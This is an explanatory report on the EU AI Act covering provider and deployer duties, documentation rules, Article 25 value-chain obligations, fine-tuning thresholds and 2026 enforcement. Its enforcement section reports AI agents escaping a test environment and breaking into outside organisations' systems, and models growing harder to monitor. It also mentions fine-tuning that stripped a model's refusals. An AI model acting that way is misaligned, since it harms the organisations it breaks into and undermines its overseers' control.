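The furniture shop's chatbot is not high-risk under the Act. The software firm must make sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI system, and both the firm and the shop must support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act does not require anyone to test whether the chatbot follows the refund policy.

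### Duties and dates

| Who | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep documentation for regulators; give separate documentation to firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | In addition, test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | As above |
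| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check data for quality and bias; reach suitable accuracy and robustness; build in logs and human oversight; assess compliance before sale; monitor afterwards | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; supervise and monitor the system; keep logs; report risks and incidents | As for high-risk systems |
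| Some deployers of systems for listed uses (Article 27) | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | December 2, 2027 |

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), and the Commission can designate other models. Model providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, or propose other means for the Commission to assess.

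Article 55 therefore requires the companies with the best access to the most capable models to test them. Those companies still run the tests and report the results themselves.

The dates for high-risk systems include an exception for designs already on sale. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exception ends when the vendor makes a significant change to the design, which may give the vendor a reason to delay improvements. For systems meant for public authorities, the exception ends no later than August 2, 2030.

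The Act requires deployers to check less than they could. *Article 26* requires them to appoint competent people to supervise a high-risk system, to keep its logs for at least six months if they control them, and to make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The Act may therefore not require a hospital to measure how many sepsis cases a tool misses unless the vendor's instructions call for it.

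A deployer that notices a problem has firmer duties. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must report a serious incident to the provider first.

The system provider must look for bias in the data it uses to train and test a hiring tool, but the employer has the evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. The employer may now process sensitive data to find bias, though the July amendment expressly creates no obligation to look for it.

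Article 27 goes further but covers fewer organisations, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It would not normally cover a retailer that screens job applicants. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment that Article 27 requires and will take comments until January 15, 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to their national authority and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change.

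### What regulators can get and what builders must receive

*Article 53* requires model providers to write two sets of documentation. Regulators can request the first, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The second is for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, and *Annex XII* lists what it must contain.

| Information | Regulators | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
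| Intended tasks, permitted uses and technical requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Data for training and testing | Yes | Type, origin and methods of selection |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | Not on the list |
| How the provider tested the model | Yes | Not on the list |
| Results of those tests | Yes | Not on the list |

The vendor of a hiring tool is therefore entitled to know how many parameters the underlying model has and how much text the model accepts at once, but has no clear right to see the results of the provider's bias tests, which would be much more useful.

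The vendor can argue that a specification sheet with no test results falls short of Article 53. Annex XII is only a minimum, and the article also requires the documentation to give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. The model provider could reply that the same provision protects trade secrets, and that the Commission's summary of the documentation doesn't mention test results either.

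The leading providers publish many of the results in system cards anyway. The gap matters more for results that a provider keeps private and for providers that publish little.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write either set of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission reasons that open models are already transparent. That is partly true, because anyone with the weights can run new tests, but the weights don't include a record of the tests the provider ran or the failures it found.

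Annex XII documentation goes to firms that build systems, so a deployer, such as a retailer that only uses a hiring tool, receives the vendor's instructions instead. Even if the model provider gave the vendor a worrying test result, the retailer would learn of it only if the vendor passed it on.

### How a customer becomes a provider

A company that buys an AI system can take on its provider's duties without training a model or writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* covers any deployer, importer, distributor or other third party that does one of three things:

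- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. The retailer that began using its recruitment tool on its own employees probably made a substantial modification.

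Suppose the furniture shop has a general chat assistant for office work and starts using it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system because hiring is on the list of sensitive uses, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The shop must now manage the risks, test for accuracy, prepare technical documentation and assess compliance. The company that sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that system.

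The shop can't do all this alone, so the seller has to cooperate. The July amendment spelled out what its help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is the closest the Act comes to giving customers the information that earlier cases showed they would need. The amendment also introduced fines for breaches, in the same band as fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

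But the seller owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exemption is reasonable, since a company that never meant to sell hiring software shouldn't have to support it. It is harsh on the shop, though, which would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the documentation, the list of failure modes or the test access. A sensible shop would not go ahead, but one that hadn't read the terms might already have ranked its applicants.

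Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't settle what form such a restriction must take, or whether the seller must also back it with technical safeguards. If one sentence in the terms of use is enough, most sellers of general-purpose systems can easily exempt themselves.

The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it must also agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The system provider could use this agreement to obtain the test results that Annex XII leaves out. Tools and components other than general-purpose models are exempt if they are under a free and open-source licence.

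Article 25 starts to apply in December 2027. Until then, a vendor can get only what its supplier agrees to provide.

### Suppliers without a contract

Written agreements suit a short chain in which all the companies know each other. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes chains where they don't. A hiring tool may rely on a chat product that relies on another company's model. The tool's vendor has a contract with the chat company but perhaps none with the model provider, which may not know the tool exists.

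The wording of Article 25 suggests that every supplier should deal directly with the vendor. Schnurr prefers to pass information along the chain, so that the vendor asks the chat company, which asks the model provider. This follows existing contracts and avoids many new ones. However, a warning can get lost at every step, and he acknowledges that the Act largely leaves unspecified what the model provider would owe the chat company.

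Agents make the problem worse because they can choose their suppliers while they run. Suppose a recruitment agent uses a search engine to look up applicants' former employers. The results influence who gets an interview, so the search engine is arguably a component of a high-risk system. But the search company doesn't know about this use, and it is very unlikely to sign an agreement with every firm whose agent sends it a query. The open-source exemption doesn't clearly help either, because a search engine can be free to use without being open-source.

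Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, unless their behaviour showed that they knew about it and accepted it. This would free the search company from the duty, and probably also many companies that publish model weights, since people who download a model rarely have a contract with its maker about a particular product. That result fits poorly with the decision to exclude general-purpose models from the open-source exemption.

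Schnurr's papers belong to a series that the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, produced with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He alone is responsible for the conclusions, but large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty. His practical objection is still strong, because nobody can sign a contract with a supplier that a program picks two seconds before using it.

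An agent can also end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. Staff might connect a general assistant to the company's files and ask it to help fill a vacancy. If it then reads the applications and ranks the candidates without being asked, it has done the work of a hiring tool. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case because it assumes that somebody has changed the system's purpose.

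Several other gaps concern who has to tell whom:

- Someone who modifies a system doesn't appear to have any direct duty to tell its original provider.
- After a serious incident, the system provider must investigate, but the article on incidents doesn't require its suppliers to help. Any such duty has to come from the written agreement.
- A system provider must keep the logs it controls. When its product calls a hosted model, some of the relevant logs are on the host's servers, where it may have no access to them.
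- A seller that has ruled out high-risk use doesn't have to help a customer that becomes a provider, but it might still owe help as the supplier of a component. The Act doesn't say which rule prevails.

Schnurr proposes a list of what suppliers might share, including how a component's performance varies over time and between settings, what tends to make it worse, how they tested it, and which updates are coming. Reports of serious incidents in other customers' systems may be the most valuable item on the list. A single employer or hospital cannot collect these reports itself, and it could act on a warning before the same thing happened to its own applicants or patients.

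Suppliers will not want to publish everything. Schnurr proposes making general information public, sharing more sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it without passing it on. A hospital could then learn that an independent party had examined a known vulnerability in its software without being told how to exploit it. Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for this arrangement, because it requires suppliers to give the information to the system provider itself. The parties could provide for a trusted third party in their contract, but sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance.

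He also suggests periodically reviewing all of a vendor's updates together, because a vendor could make ten small updates, none of them a substantial modification, and end up with a very different tool. These reviews would add paperwork.

### When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one

The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a model provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

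Suppose the furniture shop's contractor fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5,000 support conversations of about 300 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in total. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to produce the output and four to work out how the weights should change:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

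If the contractor can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training took, the guidelines provide a fallback. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The contractor's job is too small to count, because the threshold is about five million times larger. To reach it, the contractor would have to train the model on about 8 trillion tokens, or 26 billion support conversations.

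The result would be much the same if the contractor knew the original figure. When a modifier retrains all of a model's weights, the parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The modifier then crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training did, and hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. It argues that not every modification should count as a new model, and that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. People publish so many modified models that a low threshold would create a lot of paperwork, much of it about harmless hobby projects.

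The computing power used to fine-tune a model is nevertheless a poor measure of whether the model has lost its safeguards. Qi and colleagues undid many of Llama 2's refusals with a few training steps. Typical fine-tuning runs fall so far below the Act's threshold that the threshold can't separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

The threshold makes more sense as a measure of capability. According to Schnurr, the guidelines concern significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier that trained a model on trillions of new tokens might well give it new abilities. But someone can also raise the risk without adding any ability, by removing the refusals that prevented people from using the existing ones.

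Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Commission could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant, but it has said that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Even a modifier that crossed the threshold might not have to run a safety test. Its duties cover only the modification, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of adding details of the new data to the original documentation. A regulator could learn from those details that the contractor had used 5,000 support conversations, but not whether the model still refused to help with fraud.

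From December 2027, if the same contractor fine-tuned a model for a hiring tool, the tool's provider would have to assess the finished system. These rules for high-risk systems cover some of the cases the threshold misses, but they don't cover customer service, so nobody is responsible under the Act for checking what fine-tuning did to the shop's chatbot.

### Modifiers, suppliers or deployers

One response is to directly regulate those who modify a model, since they can usually compare the old and new versions before anyone uses the new one. The standards profile by Barrett and colleagues suggests something similar, but following it is voluntary.

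The main objection is that there are too many modifiers, many of them individuals or tiny firms and some of them anonymous. A law could address part of this by choosing a different trigger, such as selling the modified model or publishing it for others to use. It could also require only a public refusal test before and after fine-tuning, which would cost a contractor far less than full documentation. A dishonest modifier could still cheat, but careless modifiers who never run the test are a more common problem.

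As another approach, Orrick suggests that original model providers consider adding licence terms that require modifiers to report information such as performance. Using contracts this way doesn't require a new law or a regulator who can understand every model. It works best for hosted models, where the provider can cut off a customer that breaks the terms.

Contracts also reflect who has more bargaining power. Schnurr, who favours them, admits that unequal power and information can prevent the parties from solving every problem, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes it most necessary. The Workday case showed that a contract can keep evidence from people who need it.

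The remaining option is to put most of the duties on the companies that sell and use the finished system, as the Act does for high-risk uses. The argument for this is that harm depends heavily on the setting, and that testing the finished product covers the fine-tuned weights, instructions and tools together. However, the system provider may not know about the fine-tuning or have the original model for comparison. A regime that relied on deployers alone also could not guard against dangerous capabilities, because a deployer such as a shop has no means of testing for them.

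The case for a small duty on modifiers seems strongest for the ordinary loss of refusals. The shop's software firm could ask for the before-and-after results as a condition of buying the model, and then focus its own effort on refunds. The case seems weaker for dangerous capabilities, because modifiers usually lack the tests for them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance talks as the office's first choice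 and these powers as a fallback.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

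Two incidents from the summer then became the first real test. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

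In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as a new step in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Euronews.

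Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that it exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before releasing a model, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test in which an agent escapes from a simulation into someone else's servers doesn't fit either category well.

By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No customer could have answered these questions by testing the products.

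The regulator still relies heavily on what companies tell it. Three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell argue in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The study found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

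The AI Office has opened a channel where firms that build on models can report a model provider they believe has failed in its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. It also has a general complaint tool and another for whistleblowers. The hiring tool's vendor would have a clear complaint if it never received the Annex XII documentation. If only the bias test results were missing, it would have to rely on the vaguer requirement that the documentation give it a good understanding of the model.

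Supervision is divided in much the same way as the evidence. When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both. When different companies make them, it supervises the model provider, while national authorities usually supervise the system provider and the deployer. An investigator who wanted to know why a hiring tool rejected older applicants might need records from three companies and help from two authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

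Official guidance could settle some of the open questions about Article 25. The Commission plans to issue one set of guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Both were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June. The July amendment requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets no deadline for them, although guidance on how the Act fits with product safety law is due by August 1, 2027. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms. Schnurr reports that vendors are already asking their suppliers what help they will get, because they have to design and test their products well before December 2027.
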